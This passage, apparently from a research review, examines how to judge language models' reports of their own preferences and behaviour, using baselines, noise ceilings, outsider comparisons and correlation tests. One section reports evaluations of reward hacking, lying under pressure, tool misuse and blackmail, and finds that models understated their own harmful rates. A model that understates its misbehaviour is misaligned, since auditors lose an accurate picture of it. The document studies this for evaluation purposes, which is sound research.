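The original model might express its common sense badly, though, for example by leaving out minus signs, since the report prompt does not explain them. Its baseline would then be too low, and tastes that survived training could go unnoticed. Researchers can avoid this by using the original model's choices instead of its reports. They can have it choose for the same 100 agents, estimate its weights by regression, and correlate those with the weights it used after training. Atkinson and colleagues calculated this correlation for each agent at an early point in one model's training, but used it only to colour the points on a graph.

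The published baseline also applies only to the first experiment. GPT-4o scored .74 after training on correct reports, but that training may have taught it how to use the scale. A fair baseline for that score would be the score of an original model given the same report training but no preference training.

### Scoring the original model against its own choices

Researchers can also score the original model's reports against its own choices. This instead tests whether the model knows its *native preferences*, the ones nobody instilled. The numbers in this example are invented.

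| Attribute | Original model's report | Weight in its own choices | Learned weight after preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to centre | −60 | −50 | 80 |
| Room size | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Guest rating | 90 | 100 | −20 |
| Noise | −70 | −60 | −60 |
| Age of property | −30 | −20 | 10 |

The original model's report correlates at .99 with its own weights and at −.03 with the random weights later instilled by fine-tuning. The −.03 is the naive-model baseline. It is low because the random weights differ from the model's original preferences, so it is not evidence that the original model lacked self-knowledge.

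The first value in a graph of report accuracy over the course of training is usually the original model's score against its own choices, so it can be well above zero, as it is for most of the untrained Qwen3 models that Atkinson and colleagues tested. This value is not a baseline for the later ones, because training changes the preferences in the answer key.

### Reports of native preferences

Plunkett and colleagues' third experiment tested whether training a model to report instilled preferences also improves its reports of native ones. The team added 100 agents that had not appeared in the training data, each with a new kind of decision, so the models had to rely on their own predictions of what each character would want. In one decision, Jean Valjean, the hero of *Les Misérables*, chose between cereals.

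Each model made 100 decisions per agent, twice as many as in the first experiment, and the researchers estimated its native weights by logistic regression. They collected reports before and after report training, which this time used correct reports for all 100 original agents instead of half of them.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Native preferences, before report training | .46 | .40 |
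| Native preferences, after report training | .71 | .70 |
| Instilled preferences, before report training | .54 | .50 |
| Instilled preferences, after report training | .74 | .75 |

The 95% interval for the overall improvement on native preferences was .21 to .35. The models had therefore learned something about reporting that carried over to new characters, new decisions and preferences that fine-tuning had not instilled. Plunkett and colleagues conclude that the training improved the models' ability to explain their behaviour more generally.

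Common sense is a serious alternative explanation because the weights were not random. Suppose a model expects Jean Valjean, who went to prison for stealing bread, to want a cheap and filling cereal. It will choose that cereal for him and report high weights on cheapness and size. Another reader of the novel could give the same report without knowing anything about the model. Chen and colleagues note that Nisbett and Wilson made this point about people, whose explanations, when they come from prior theories, are accurate whenever those theories happen to be correct.

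Report training probably did not teach the models to rely on common sense, because its examples used random weights, about half of which went against ordinary tastes. But it could have taught them to express the common sense they already had, for instance by using minus signs as intended. Before report training, both models scored lower on native preferences than on random ones, although common sense should have made the native ones easier. Confusion about minus signs might help explain this. Another possible reason is that native weights vary less, which makes any correlation harder to achieve.

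Plunkett and colleagues do not report a baseline for this experiment, and the original model would be a poor one. Its native preferences are presumably close to those of the preference-trained model, so its reports could be accurate because of either common sense or self-knowledge. The comparison needs a predictor with the same common sense and practice with the scale but no access to the tested model, such as a different model with the same report training. An easier option is to ask the tested model what most readers would expect Jean Valjean to want, much as Blandfort and Pawar asked models about AI agents in general. But if these answers were as accurate as its reports, the result would be ambiguous, because a model might use its own preferences to guess what most readers think.

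A partial correlation could then show whether the model's reports contain anything beyond common sense. Suppose the common-sense predictions correlate at .80 with GPT-4o's reports. If the predictions also correlate at .60 with its native weights, the correlation of .71 between reports and native weights falls to a partial correlation of .48, and the reports contain a good deal of information specific to the model. If the predictions correlate at .85 with the native weights, the partial correlation is only .09.

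Different models can have very similar native preferences. *The Quine Test* (Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman, 2026) gave ten models 110 questions with two options each, such as whether to use a memorable rounded figure or the exact, awkward one in a headline. It scored agreement from 0 to 1, where 1 means that two models chose each option at the same rate as each other on every question. Two runs of the same model scored .979, and unrelated models scored about .89.

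Babu and colleagues tested whether a model's description of itself would enable another model to make the same choices. In one case, GLM-4.5-Air agreed with DeepSeek-V3 at .886 without reading DeepSeek-V3's self-description and at .831 after reading it. On average, self-descriptions of native preferences did not raise agreement. When the researchers assigned a model preferences through a written policy, the self-description it wrote under that policy raised agreement by .185. They caution that this contrast does not isolate the cause, partly because the assigned preferences left more room for improvement. Their scale is not a correlation, so the .886 cannot be applied precisely to cereal preferences, but it shows how misleading raw agreement on native preferences can be.

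### Constant answers and shuffled reports

Some baselines do not need another model. The simplest is a *constant answer*, such as 0 for every weight. It has no correlation with anything because it never varies, but it is a useful reference point for measures of error.

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) made this kind of comparison part of the score. It asked models questions about their own behaviour, such as whether an edit to a prompt would change their answer. A model whose answer changes after only 5% of edits can be right 95% of the time by always predicting no change, without knowing which edits matter. Raw scores for numerical predictions can also be high for poor predictions. Claude Opus 4.7 gave itself a 60% chance of answering a question correctly and got it wrong in all five attempts, but still earned .64 out of 1, because the score is 1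 minus the squared error.

Zeng and colleagues therefore calculate a *skill score*:

skill = raw score − score of the best dummy predictor.

A *dummy predictor* ignores the individual question. For multiple-choice questions it always gives the most common correct answer, and for numerical questions it gives the average of the correct answers. The model that always predicts no change has a raw score of .95 and a skill of 0. Of 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest average skill across nine kinds of question, at .147. Even that average is inflated, because the dummy predictor scores zero on the two kinds of question that ask for free text, so a model's whole raw score on them counts as skill.

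The maximum skill is 1 minus the dummy's score, so it varies from task to task. In the example with a 95% raw score, even perfect predictions would have a skill of only .05. The next table applies the method to preference weights, rescaled from [−100, 100] to [0, 1]. It assumes that the learned weights are uniformly distributed and that the reports have the same average and spread.

| Reports | Raw score | Skill | Share of maximum skill |
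|---|---|---|---|
| Always the average | .917 | 0 | 0% |
| Correlation of .50 | .917 | 0 | 0% |
| Correlation of .54 | .923 | .007 | 8% |
| Correlation of .74 | .957 | .040 | 48% |
| Exactly right | 1 | .083 | 100% |

At a correlation of .50, the figure for GPT-4o-mini, the reports would have the same squared error as a constant answer. They would still contain information, because making the numbers less extreme would reduce the error. At a correlation of .54, multiplying every report by .54 would raise the skill score from 8% to 29% of its maximum. Researchers can therefore use a skill score to check whether the reports are usable as they stand, and a correlation to check whether they contain information that could be extracted. For preference weights, the skill score also depends on how researchers put the reported and learned weights on a common scale.

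Shuffling is the natural baseline for a correlation. Researchers match each agent's learned weights with the report for a randomly chosen other agent, recalculate the correlation, and repeat many times. The shuffled reports keep the model's tendency to favor certain numbers, such as round or positive ones, but are paired with the wrong agents. If the target weights are random, the shuffled correlations should average about zero, and nearly all should fall between −.1 and .1.

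For native preferences, the average could be higher. Language models wrote most of Plunkett and colleagues' scenarios and may have tended to list the most important attributes first. A model that gave larger numbers to attributes near the top of the list would then score above zero even with the wrong agent's report. Shuffling the reports while keeping each number in its place on the list would reveal this.

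Researchers can also shuffle the five reported weights within each agent. This preserves each agent's average reported weight but removes the information about which attribute matters most. If GPT-4o's pooled correlation stayed well above zero after this shuffle, part of its .54 would come from tracking whether an agent's weights are high or low overall.

*Another agent's report* is a more demanding comparison if both agents face the same decision. Suppose Prometheus and Hamlet both choose hotels, with different random weights. The report for Prometheus should match the model's choices for Prometheus better than the report for Hamlet does. If the two reports were identical while the choices differed, the model would have learned something about hotels in this experiment but would be unable to report how the two agents' preferences differ. Plunkett and colleagues gave every agent a different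 kind of decision, so this test would require new agents.

### An outsider with too little evidence

The low naive-model baseline shows that preference training changed what the models report, but it doesn't show how. The original model has no facts about what each agent likes, so the baseline would be low even if fine-tuning had stored such facts separately from the preferences themselves. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* describes this possibility.

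The baseline also cannot establish privileged access. Singh and colleagues accept it as a check that a model cannot guess the random weights from common sense. But the original model had no evidence for estimating the weights, because it had seen neither the training examples nor any of the preference-trained model's choices.

An outsider with that evidence could do much better. A regression on an agent's 50 training choices should recover the target weights with a correlation of roughly .97. GPT-4o's learned weights correlate with the targets at .84, so if the errors are unrelated, the outsider's estimates would correlate with the learned weights at about .81. The correlation for GPT-4o's own reports was .54. Zeng and colleagues likewise found that models did not consistently predict their own behaviour better than other models predicted it.

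## Comparing with other models and outside observers

A harder test than the naive-model baseline compares a model's description of itself with a well-informed outsider's description of it. If the outsider had all the evidence that could have informed the model's report and still did worse, the model probably has privileged access. If the outsider did equally well, the report may be accurate without depending on such access.

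The result depends on what researchers give the outsider.

| What the outsider gets | Example | What the model's advantage would rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about this model | Someone describes AI agents in general | The report is only general knowledge |
| The same prompt | Another model answers the same question | The prompt gives the answer away |
| The model's past choices | A person or a regression estimates the weights | The report needs only what the choices reveal |
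| The same fine-tuning data | Another model learns from the same examples | The answer follows from the training data |

### Two models trained on the same facts

By the definition in *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), a model knows a fact about itself through introspection if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the first model's training data and the same question, does not.

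The researchers asked models about short, hypothetical responses. For example, a model had to imagine completing the phrase "Near the summits of Mount" and give the second character of its response, without writing the response first. The researchers asked for a property of the response because a model could give the response itself by simply completing the phrase.

They first fine-tuned Llama 70B on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the same number and mix of examples, all describing the trained Llama. Both models had to predict Llama's behaviour on six kinds of task that were not in the training. They also repeated the experiment with the roles reversed.

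| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Its own accuracy | The other model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

The reversal matters because GPT-4o is generally the more capable model. If capability explained the results, GPT-4o should have predicted Llama better than Llama predicted itself. More data would probably not have closed the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

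In another experiment, the team changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no questions about GPT-4o itself. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

The self-advantage did not extend to every kind of behaviour. Llama correctly predicted whether it would change its answer after a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o correctly predicted Llama's behaviour 76.5% of the time. Models also failed to predict properties of their longer responses, such as the sentiment of a movie review they would write. Binder and colleagues suggest that the models succeed by *self-simulation*, computing the response internally and then identifying the property, which would work for a single word but probably not for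 a whole review.

Plunkett and colleagues point out that self-simulation shows that a model knows what it would output, not that it knows the process behind that output. Their own task is harder to solve by self-simulation, because simulating one choice between two hotels would give only the letter A or B, which reveals little about five separate weights.

### People who watched someone else choose

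In their human experiments, Morris and colleagues paired each outside observer with an earlier participant and showed the observer all 100 of that person's decisions. Observers looked at each pair of options for seven seconds, learned which one the person had picked, and had to press the same button. They then estimated the person's weights by answering the same questions the person had answered.

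To make sure the observers tried hard, the psychologists paid them a bonus for accuracy, which the original participants had not received. After exclusions, 212 observers remained in the study of homes and 209 in the study of movies.

| | Homes | Movies |
|---|---|---|
| People describing their own weights | .80 | .57 |
| Observers describing someone else's | .63 | .32 |
| Difference | .17 | .25 |
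| Variance explained by own reports, relative to observers' | 2 times | 5 times |

The observers did fairly well, so some of people's accuracy could come from watching themselves choose or from general knowledge about homes and movies. Their remaining advantage over the observers could come from introspection, but also from other private knowledge. Someone who lives in Manhattan, for example, might know that they accept small homes in exchange for a good location. Observers who were demographically closer to the person they watched should share more of that knowledge, yet they were no more accurate. People with more experience of choosing homes or movies also did not describe their weights better. Both results count against the private-knowledge explanation, although the psychologists do not rule it out.

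The observers also didn't make the best possible use of what they saw. The fitted weights used for scoring came from those same 100 choices, so an observer with the psychologists' software could have reproduced them exactly. The study therefore shows that people describe their own weights better than attentive strangers do, but it doesn't show that they know something that can't be inferred from their choices.

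### Outsiders that resemble the model

A model might also appear to have self-knowledge because it is compared with a very different model. Suppose a Llama model answers questions about itself using general knowledge that most Llama models share. Its answers will probably fit its own behaviour better than they fit GPT-4o's, but they would fit another Llama's just as well.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested for this with 21 open models. They measured each model's grammatical knowledge directly by comparing the probabilities it gave to two nearly identical sentences, only one of which was grammatical. They also asked the model which sentence was better. For every pair of models, A and B, they correlated A's answers with B's probabilities, using 294 sentence pairs on which the models did not nearly all agree.

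A's answers fitted B's probabilities better when the two models were more alike. Once the researchers allowed for this similarity, the fit was no better when A and B were the same model. The strictest comparison used near-twins, versions of one model that had started training from different random settings. A model's answers did not fit its own probabilities better than its twin's by a statistically significant margin.

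A second experiment asked models which of two words should come next. It included nonsense sentences and random strings of words, which have no correct answer that could lead the models to agree, and again found no self-advantage. Song and colleagues argue that *Looking Inward* did not control for similarity in this way. But their experiments don't refute *Looking Inward*, because they did not train the models to describe themselves. The models' answers also correlated only weakly with the probabilities (at most .25 on the grammar task, even within one model), which left little room for a self-advantage to appear.

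Researchers could create two nearly identical copies by fine-tuning the same original model twice on the same choices, with the examples in a different order. The copies would have the same general knowledge and training data, but their learned weights would probably deviate from the target weights in slightly different ways. If each copy's reports matched its own learned weights more closely than they matched the other copy's, the similarity between the copies could not explain the difference.

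### Outsiders that see only the prompt

An outside observer that sees only the prompt can be much simpler than a language model. Singh and colleagues re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels based on their own internal activity. In one experiment, the prompt contained a false statement that conflicted with a fact the model had learned, and the labels described how strongly the model's internal activity favoured each. Llama 3 70B predicted one set of these labels with 46% accuracy, while a basic classifier given only the initial representations of two names from the example, such as France and Rome, reached 50%. Predicting the labels this accurately therefore did not require access to the model's internal activity.

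Reports of instilled preferences easily pass this test, because nothing in the prompt reveals whether Prometheus likes noise. Besides privileged access, Singh and colleagues would still require evidence that the model represents its own internal states.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, add the condition that a process counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process available to an outsider using the same amount of computation or less. One of their examples is a person who wakes up, reads a thermometer that someone used on them while they slept, and correctly says that they have a fever. The report is true and the person's temperature caused it, but anyone else could have read the same thermometer.

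They applied the idea to a model's *sampling temperature*, the setting that controls how random its output is. Four models wrote a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) and then judged whether their own temperature was high or low. The models almost always answered high if the prompt had asked for a crazy sentence and low if it had asked for a factual one, whatever the real setting. Models judging their own temperature were no more accurate than other models that saw the same prompt and sentence, and neither did better than chance.

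### Behaviour that models have in common

Blandfort and Pawar made the broadest comparison, though they tested native behaviour rather than instilled weights. Seven of their nine evaluations covered demographic bias, factual knowledge, giving in to pushback, reward hacking (choosing an answer for its points while believing it wrong), misuse of tools, lying under pressure, and harmful actions such as blackmail. The other two used a simulated airline service desk to measure how often a model broke company policy and how often it passed the customer to a human. They tested six smaller models and three frontier models from six labs, and ran each frontier model with and without reasoning, which gave twelve entries in total.

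The models predicted how often they would show each behaviour in different conditions. The scores below are average correlations between the predictions and what the models did.

| Information available | Model's answers about itself | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | .04 | .16, same question about AI agents in general |
| Model's own record in other conditions | .19 | .28, a different model reading the same record |
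| Exact test questions | .24 | .28, same question about AI agents in general |
| Exact test questions | .24 | .35, average of other models' answers about themselves |
| Other models' measured behaviour | Not asked | .53, average of that behaviour |

Asking about the model itself never helped. With the exact test questions, the difference between .24 and .28 was too small to be reliable, but its 95% interval (−.10 to .03) rules out more than a slight self-advantage. The .35 is a less fair comparison because it comes from averaging several models' answers, which removes some of their individual errors.

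A more even comparison tested whether each model's answers about itself fitted its own behaviour better than other models' behaviour. The answers correlated at .27 with the model's own behaviour and at .25 with other models' behaviour, a self-advantage of .02. In the data used to develop the tests, the self-advantage was concentrated in two evaluations, factual knowledge and misuse of tools. In the final data, it almost vanished for factual knowledge and reversed for misuse of tools.

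One objection is that a model asked about AI agents in general might use itself as the example, so that its general answer already contains self-knowledge. There is some evidence of this in the development data on factual knowledge. When models predicted the scores of another model by name, their predictions correlated at .28 with their own scores and .21 with the named model's. But if self-knowledge regularly entered all of a model's answers, those answers should fit its own behaviour clearly better than other models' behaviour, and the gap is only .02.

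A low score could also mean that the models behaved alike and there was little individual to know. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the *self-specific share* of the variation in a model's behaviour as

1 − (r_pool / c)²,

where r_pool is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the average behaviour of the other models, and c is the noise ceiling. The share was about .04 for factual knowledge, since models mostly find the same subjects hard. It was much larger for demographic bias, yet there the models' answers about themselves scored .26, exactly the same as their answers about AI agents in general. The models differed, but describing themselves did not capture the differences any better.

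With the average behaviour of other models held constant, a model's answers still correlated weakly with its own behaviour (.12). This could reflect modest self-knowledge, or a reading of the test questions that the average doesn't capture. Frontier models were not detectably better than smaller ones at describing themselves, although the intervals were wide enough to allow a modest advantage.

Fine-tuning four models on their own behaviour seems to have given them some self-specific knowledge. On demographic bias, all four described their own behaviour more accurately afterwards. For three of them, the average behaviour of other models also became a better predictor of their behaviour, so the training had made these models more typical. After subtracting this change, gains in correlation of .07 to .29 remained. The improvement did not spread broadly to other kinds of behaviour.

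Zeng and colleagues also trained models to predict how often an edit to a prompt would change their own answers, then tested each model on its own behaviour and on another model's. Qwen could outperform Llama even at predicting Llama's behaviour. The pairing of Qwen3-8B with GPT-OSS-20B was an exception, where the models did have an advantage in predicting their own behaviour. Overall, general capability mattered at least as much as whether a model was predicting its own behaviour.

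These results conflict with *Looking Inward* less than they seem to. *Looking Inward* found a clear self-advantage in predicting features of a short response, which a model might simulate. It found no self-advantage in predicting whether a model would change its answer under questioning, which resembles the edits that Zeng and colleagues studied and the pushback in Blandfort and Pawar's evaluations.

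None of this shows that models lack self-knowledge of instilled preferences. A general description of AI often fits all ordinary models because they learned many of the same habits from similar text, whereas randomly drawn weights have no such shared pattern. By Blandfort and Pawar's formula, the self-specific share of GPT-4o's learned weights is about .99 if the outsider is the original model, whose reports correlate with those weights at only .10. That share falls sharply when the outsider has access to the choices.

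### Outsiders who know the instilled preferences

An outsider who ran the experimenters' regression on the same choices would reproduce the answer key and score 1. A fairer test would give the outsider a new set of 50 choices per agent. The outsider's score would then equal the reliability of the learned weights, which is between .71 and .94 based on the noise ceiling.

| Source of the estimates | Correlation with GPT-4o's learned weights |
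|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o, given the report prompt | .10 |
| GPT-4o after preference training | .54 |
| GPT-4o after report training as well | .74 |
| Regression on the 50 training choices (estimated) | About .81 |
| Regression on 50 new choices by GPT-4o (estimated) | .71 to .94 |

The untrained reports score lower than both regressions. The reports after report training could match the regression on new choices only if the learned weights were quite noisy.

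In that comparison, the outsider gets many more questions than the model needs for a report. The cost condition concerns what the outsider could learn from a similar amount of computation. Counting prompts is a reasonable way to compare the two, because choice prompts and report prompts are about the same length and a choice requires a shorter answer.

A simple method is enough to show the outsider's position. For each choice, take the attribute differences between the chosen and the rejected option, then add these up over n choices. If the differences are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, and the model always follows its weights, the totals for k attributes correlate with the true weights at about

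r ≈ .98 / √(1 + (kπ/2 − 1) / n).

The .98 allows for the unknown overall size of each agent's weights. The term inside the root shrinks as more choices average out the irrelevant parts of the differences. With five attributes, one choice gives a correlation of about .35, three give .54 and ten give .75. These figures ignore noise in the answer key, which would lower them slightly.

GPT-4o's .54 is based on ten reports per agent. An outsider would need only about three choices to match it and would do considerably better with ten. A single report is more competitive. If the average of ten reports had a reliability of .95, as assumed earlier for illustration, one report would correlate with the learned weights at about .45, roughly what an outsider could achieve with two choices. Whether the reports meet the cost condition of Song and colleagues therefore depends on how many prompts the model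 and the outsider may each use.

### One trained model's reports as a description of another

Plunkett and colleagues' two models can also be compared with each other because both learned from the same 5,000 choices. GPT-4o-mini's report on Macbeth's taste in condos may therefore describe how GPT-4o chooses for Macbeth, even though GPT-4o-mini has no access to GPT-4o.

Two models that learned the same target weights can be told apart only by their departures from those weights. For GPT-4o, decision fit was .84, so the target explains .84², or .71, of the variance in the learned weights, and at most .29 can be specific to the model. If the noise ceiling is no higher than .97, estimation noise accounts for at least .06 of the variance, leaving no more than about .24. Departures that both models share, such as the same remaining preference for large condos, would reduce this figure further.

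Researchers can test for self-specific knowledge by scoring each model's reports against both models' learned weights. The next table gives the expected correlations in two extreme cases, one where the reports follow only the training rule and one where they follow each model's own weights, including its departures from the rule. The second case assumes that the noise ceiling is .97 and that the two models' departures are unrelated.

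| Reports by | Learned weights of | Reports follow the training rule | Reports follow the model's own weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | .54 | .54 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | .56 | .42 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | .50 | .50 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | .48 | .39 |

The cross-comparisons could show whether the reports follow only the rule or each model's own weights. If they follow only the rule, GPT-4o should describe GPT-4o-mini slightly better than it describes itself, because GPT-4o-mini learned the rule more closely. If they follow each model's own weights, both models should describe themselves better by more than .1. The figures for each model's reports on itself are the published ones and are the same in both cases, so they can't distinguish between them.

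In their first experiment, Plunkett and colleagues compared each preference-trained model with its original version, not with the other trained model. The cross-comparison can be done with the learned and reported weights from that experiment, without new training or prompts. A clear self-advantage in both directions would be evidence of privileged access. Finding no advantage would be harder to interpret, because the departures might be mostly noise or the same in both models, leaving almost nothing self-specific to report.

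### Does a report need to beat an outsider?

A model's report of its preferences can be useful even if an outsider could describe them equally well. Someone deciding whether to let a model book hotels is unlikely to have tested it on 50 choices first, so they need a report that is more accurate than their own guess. GPT-4o's reports do well by that standard. Zeng and colleagues take the same practical view in their benchmark, which counts a self-description as correct whenever it matches the model's behaviour, whatever information it came from.

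Reports could be more valuable for complicated decisions. By the formula above, an outsider needs about three choices to match a correlation of .54 when a decision has five attributes, but more than 30 when it has fifty. A report would still take one prompt, if the model could describe fifty weights as well as five. An outsider using regression must also know which attributes to include, while a model might name one that nobody had considered. The published preference experiments do not test whether models can do this, because the report prompt lists the attributes.

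The source of a report matters more when nobody can check it. A report based on general knowledge of AI will tend to be right about typical models and wrong about unusual ones, which a safety auditor most needs to find. Models' descriptions of themselves may also be biased. Blandfort and Pawar found that models shown only a description of the situation gave lower rates for themselves than for AI agents in general, by 15 percentage points, on the six evaluations where a high rate would be harmful. Since the answers about AI agents in general were at least as accurate, an auditor would do better to ask about agents in general. In small trials, Zeng and colleagues found that self-reports could provide useful ideas for testing safeguards or improving prompts, but the benefits were small and varied by setting.

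A report of instilled preferences that follows only the training rule would help a user who wants to know roughly how the model chooses. It would be much less useful to a developer who already knows the rule and wants to find where the training failed.

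## How the ceiling and the comparison change the verdict

Researchers could describe GPT-4o's report accuracy of .54 as half of what was possible, as more than two thirds of it, or as barely better than an outsider's guess. A *normalised score* shows which ceiling and baseline lie behind each description:

normalised score = (r − b) / (c − b),

where r is report accuracy, b is the baseline and c is the ceiling. A score of 0 means that the reports do no better than the baseline, and 1 means that they reach the ceiling. The next table applies the formula to the correlations that Plunkett and colleagues published, with the human results of Morris and colleagues as two further ceilings.

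| Baseline | Ceiling | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | .54 | .50 |
| Naive model (.10 and −.01) | 1 | .49 | .50 |
| Naive model | Decision fit (.84 and .87) | .59 | .58 |
| Naive model | Accuracy after report training (.74 and .75) | .69 | .67 |
| Naive model | Highest per-person human average, as Plunkett and colleagues give it (.80) | .63 | .63 |
| Naive model | Lowest pooled human result (.52) | 1.05 | .96 |

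Before any adjustment, GPT-4o scores .04 higher than GPT-4o-mini. Subtracting the naive baseline puts GPT-4o-mini slightly ahead, because GPT-4o's baseline is higher. Using decision fit as the ceiling puts GPT-4o back ahead, because GPT-4o-mini learned its preferences more closely and therefore has a higher ceiling.

That last reversal shows a weakness of the score. A model that learns its preferences badly has a ceiling that is easier to reach. Using the level after report training as the ceiling has a similar flaw, because a model that gains little from the training appears to have been near its best already. With a baseline of 0, a model that went from .30 to .32 would score .94.

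None of these changes in the models' order is meaningful. By a rough calculation from the published intervals, each score that uses the naive baseline and one of the first three ceilings has a standard error of .05 to .07. The gap between the two models is then always below .02, with a standard error of .07 to .10. The order also depends on whether the scores use correlations or squared correlations. With the naive baseline and a ceiling of 1, squaring every term gives .28 for GPT-4o and .25 for GPT-4o-mini.

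Larger differences remain when the ceiling changes. In the Qwen3-32B run that Atkinson and colleagues studied most closely, report accuracy rose from about .25 early in training to .83 later. Dividing each figure by the decision fit at the time (.82 and .92) gives .30 and .90, so the rise is about the same size.

### Which claim each baseline supports

The baseline affects what a score means more than the ceiling does. The table below keeps GPT-4o's decision fit of .84 as the ceiling and changes only the baseline. Nobody has published an other-model baseline for this experiment, so the table's value of .50 for it is hypothetical.

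| Baseline | GPT-4o's score | Claim that a score reliably above 0 would support |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | .64 | The reports carry information about the learned weights |
| Naive model, .10 | .59 | Preference training changed the reports, bringing them closer to the learned weights |
| Other model, .50 (hypothetical) | .12 | The model knows more about its weights than this outsider |

The reports are the same in every row. Someone who wants a rough description of how GPT-4o chooses can rely on the first row (.64), but a claim that GPT-4o has privileged access should be judged by the last row (.12).

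The normalised score becomes unstable when the baseline is close to the ceiling. If the other model scored .50, GPT-4o's normalised score would range from −.09 to .35 across the 95% interval for its report accuracy (.47 to .62). If the outsider were a regression on the 50 training choices, whose score was estimated earlier at .81, GPT-4o's normalised score would be −9. The plain difference of −.27 is much easier to interpret, so researchers should report differences when they compare a model with a strong outsider.

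Reports with a normalised score of 0 can still add information to the baseline. Suppose a model's reports and an outsider's guesses each correlate at .50 with the learned weights but are uncorrelated with each other. The best linear combination of the two would correlate at .71. To find out whether reports add information, researchers need a partial correlation or a combined prediction.

Earlier researchers found that models could predict their own internal activity better than chance, and took this as evidence of introspection. When Singh and colleagues used simple classifiers as the baseline instead, the same predictions no longer supported the claim that the models had access to their internal states.

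A baseline can also be too demanding for the question. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, the models' own answers (.24) would score −.62 if the baseline were the average behaviour of other models (.53) and the ceiling were 1. But that average uses measurements the model was never given, and Blandfort and Pawar say that self-predictions need not beat it.

One normalised score cannot replace the separate comparisons, because each baseline tests a different claim. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* compares a model's reports of changes to its computation with sham trials, random disturbances of similar impact and an observer who sees only the text. It gives a separate result for each comparison because the data don't determine how to weight them in a total.

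### Judging a difference between two scores

The interval for GPT-4o's report accuracy clearly excludes zero but includes the hypothetical baseline of .50. That isn't enough to tell whether the accuracy differs from the baseline, because the uncertainty of a difference depends on how the two scores are related.

*cocor* (Diedenhofen and Musch, 2015), which introduces software for comparing correlations, warns against treating one significant and one non-significant correlation as evidence of a difference. *Are alternative variables in a set differently associated with a target variable?* (García‐Pérez, 2024) gives an example. Among 73 students, grades in a programming course correlated significantly with a ratio of finger lengths on the right hand (−.22) but not with the same ratio on the left hand (−.13). A direct test found no significant difference between the two correlations (p = .46).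 It would be the same mistake to conclude that the naive baselines of the two GPT models differ because only GPT-4o's is significantly above zero.

The right test for comparing two correlations depends on what data they share. GPT-4o's own reports and an outsider's guesses are both scored against GPT-4o's learned weights. The correlations for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini use separate reports and separate learned weights, but the same agents. They would be independent only if the models were tested on different agents.

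For two correlations with a shared answer key, García‐Pérez compared ten tests in simulations and found five acceptable for normally distributed data. The preferred one, Williams's test, calculates

t = (r₁ − r₂) √[ (n − 3)(1 + r₁₂) / (2R + r̄²(1 − r₁₂)³(n − 3)/(n − 1)) ],

with R = 1 − r₁² − r₂² − r₁₂² + 2r₁r₂r₁₂. Here r₁ and r₂ are the two scores, r̄ is their average, r₁₂ is the correlation between the two sets of guesses, and n is the number of attributes. For GPT-4o's .54, a hypothetical outsider's .50 and 500 attributes, the result depends heavily on r₁₂.

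| Correlation between reports and outsider's guesses | t | p |
|---|---|---|
| .3 | 0.95 | .34 |
| .8 | 1.69 | .09 |
| .9 | 2.37 | .02 |

If the two sets of guesses are very similar, they share most of their errors, and those errors cancel in the comparison. A gap of .04 can then be statistically significant even though .50 lies inside the interval for .54. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) makes the same case for ordinary model evaluations and recommends analysing the difference on each question when two models answer the same questions.

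These p-values are probably too small. García‐Pérez found that Williams's test gives too many false positives when all the variables are uniformly distributed and the true correlations are well above zero, and preference weights may be close to that case. The test also treats the 500 attributes as independent, although they come in groups of five.

Miller found that allowing for groups of questions about the same passage tripled the standard error on one reading test but raised it by only 10% on another. In preference experiments, drawing the weights at random reduces this effect somewhat. If a model reports all five of Macbeth's weights too high, the error mostly averages out across agents, because his true weights are as likely to be low as high. But the standard error could still rise if the model reports some agents' preferences much better than others'. By a rough calculation, if the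 slope relating reports to learned weights varied between agents with a standard deviation of .3, the standard error for GPT-4o would rise from .038 to about .048, and the interval would be about .45 to .63.

Researchers can allow for both the grouping and the shared answer key by resampling agents. They draw 100 agents at random from the original 100, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. They keep each agent's learned weights together with the model's reports and the baseline's guesses for that agent, then recalculate the baseline, the ceiling and the scores. They repeat the whole process, including the draw, a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The same procedure gives an interval for a difference or for a normalised score.

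*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does something similar when it resamples whole questions, because different wordings of one question are not independent. It also runs its comparison on two samples from the same model, where there is no true difference. A preference experiment could include this check by collecting two sets of reports from one model, with different pairs of options, and comparing their scores.

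Atkinson and colleagues calculate standard errors across agents, which accounts for the grouping, but neither that method nor resampling accounts for the variation between training runs. If someone fine-tuned GPT-4o again on the same choices, its report accuracy might change by more than the .04 that separates it from GPT-4o-mini. To claim that one kind of model reports better than another, researchers need several training runs of each.

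Comparing many models also raises the chance of finding a false difference. Five model sizes give ten pairs, and even if no two sizes differed, ten independent tests at the usual .05 threshold would produce at least one false difference 40% of the time. García‐Pérez argues that no correction is necessary when each test supports only its own claim. But a ranking is a claim about all the pairs at once, so a correction is appropriate. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six models on 1,497 shared questions and concluded that claims about their ranking are justified only when the analysis accounts for both the pairing of answers by question and the number of comparisons.

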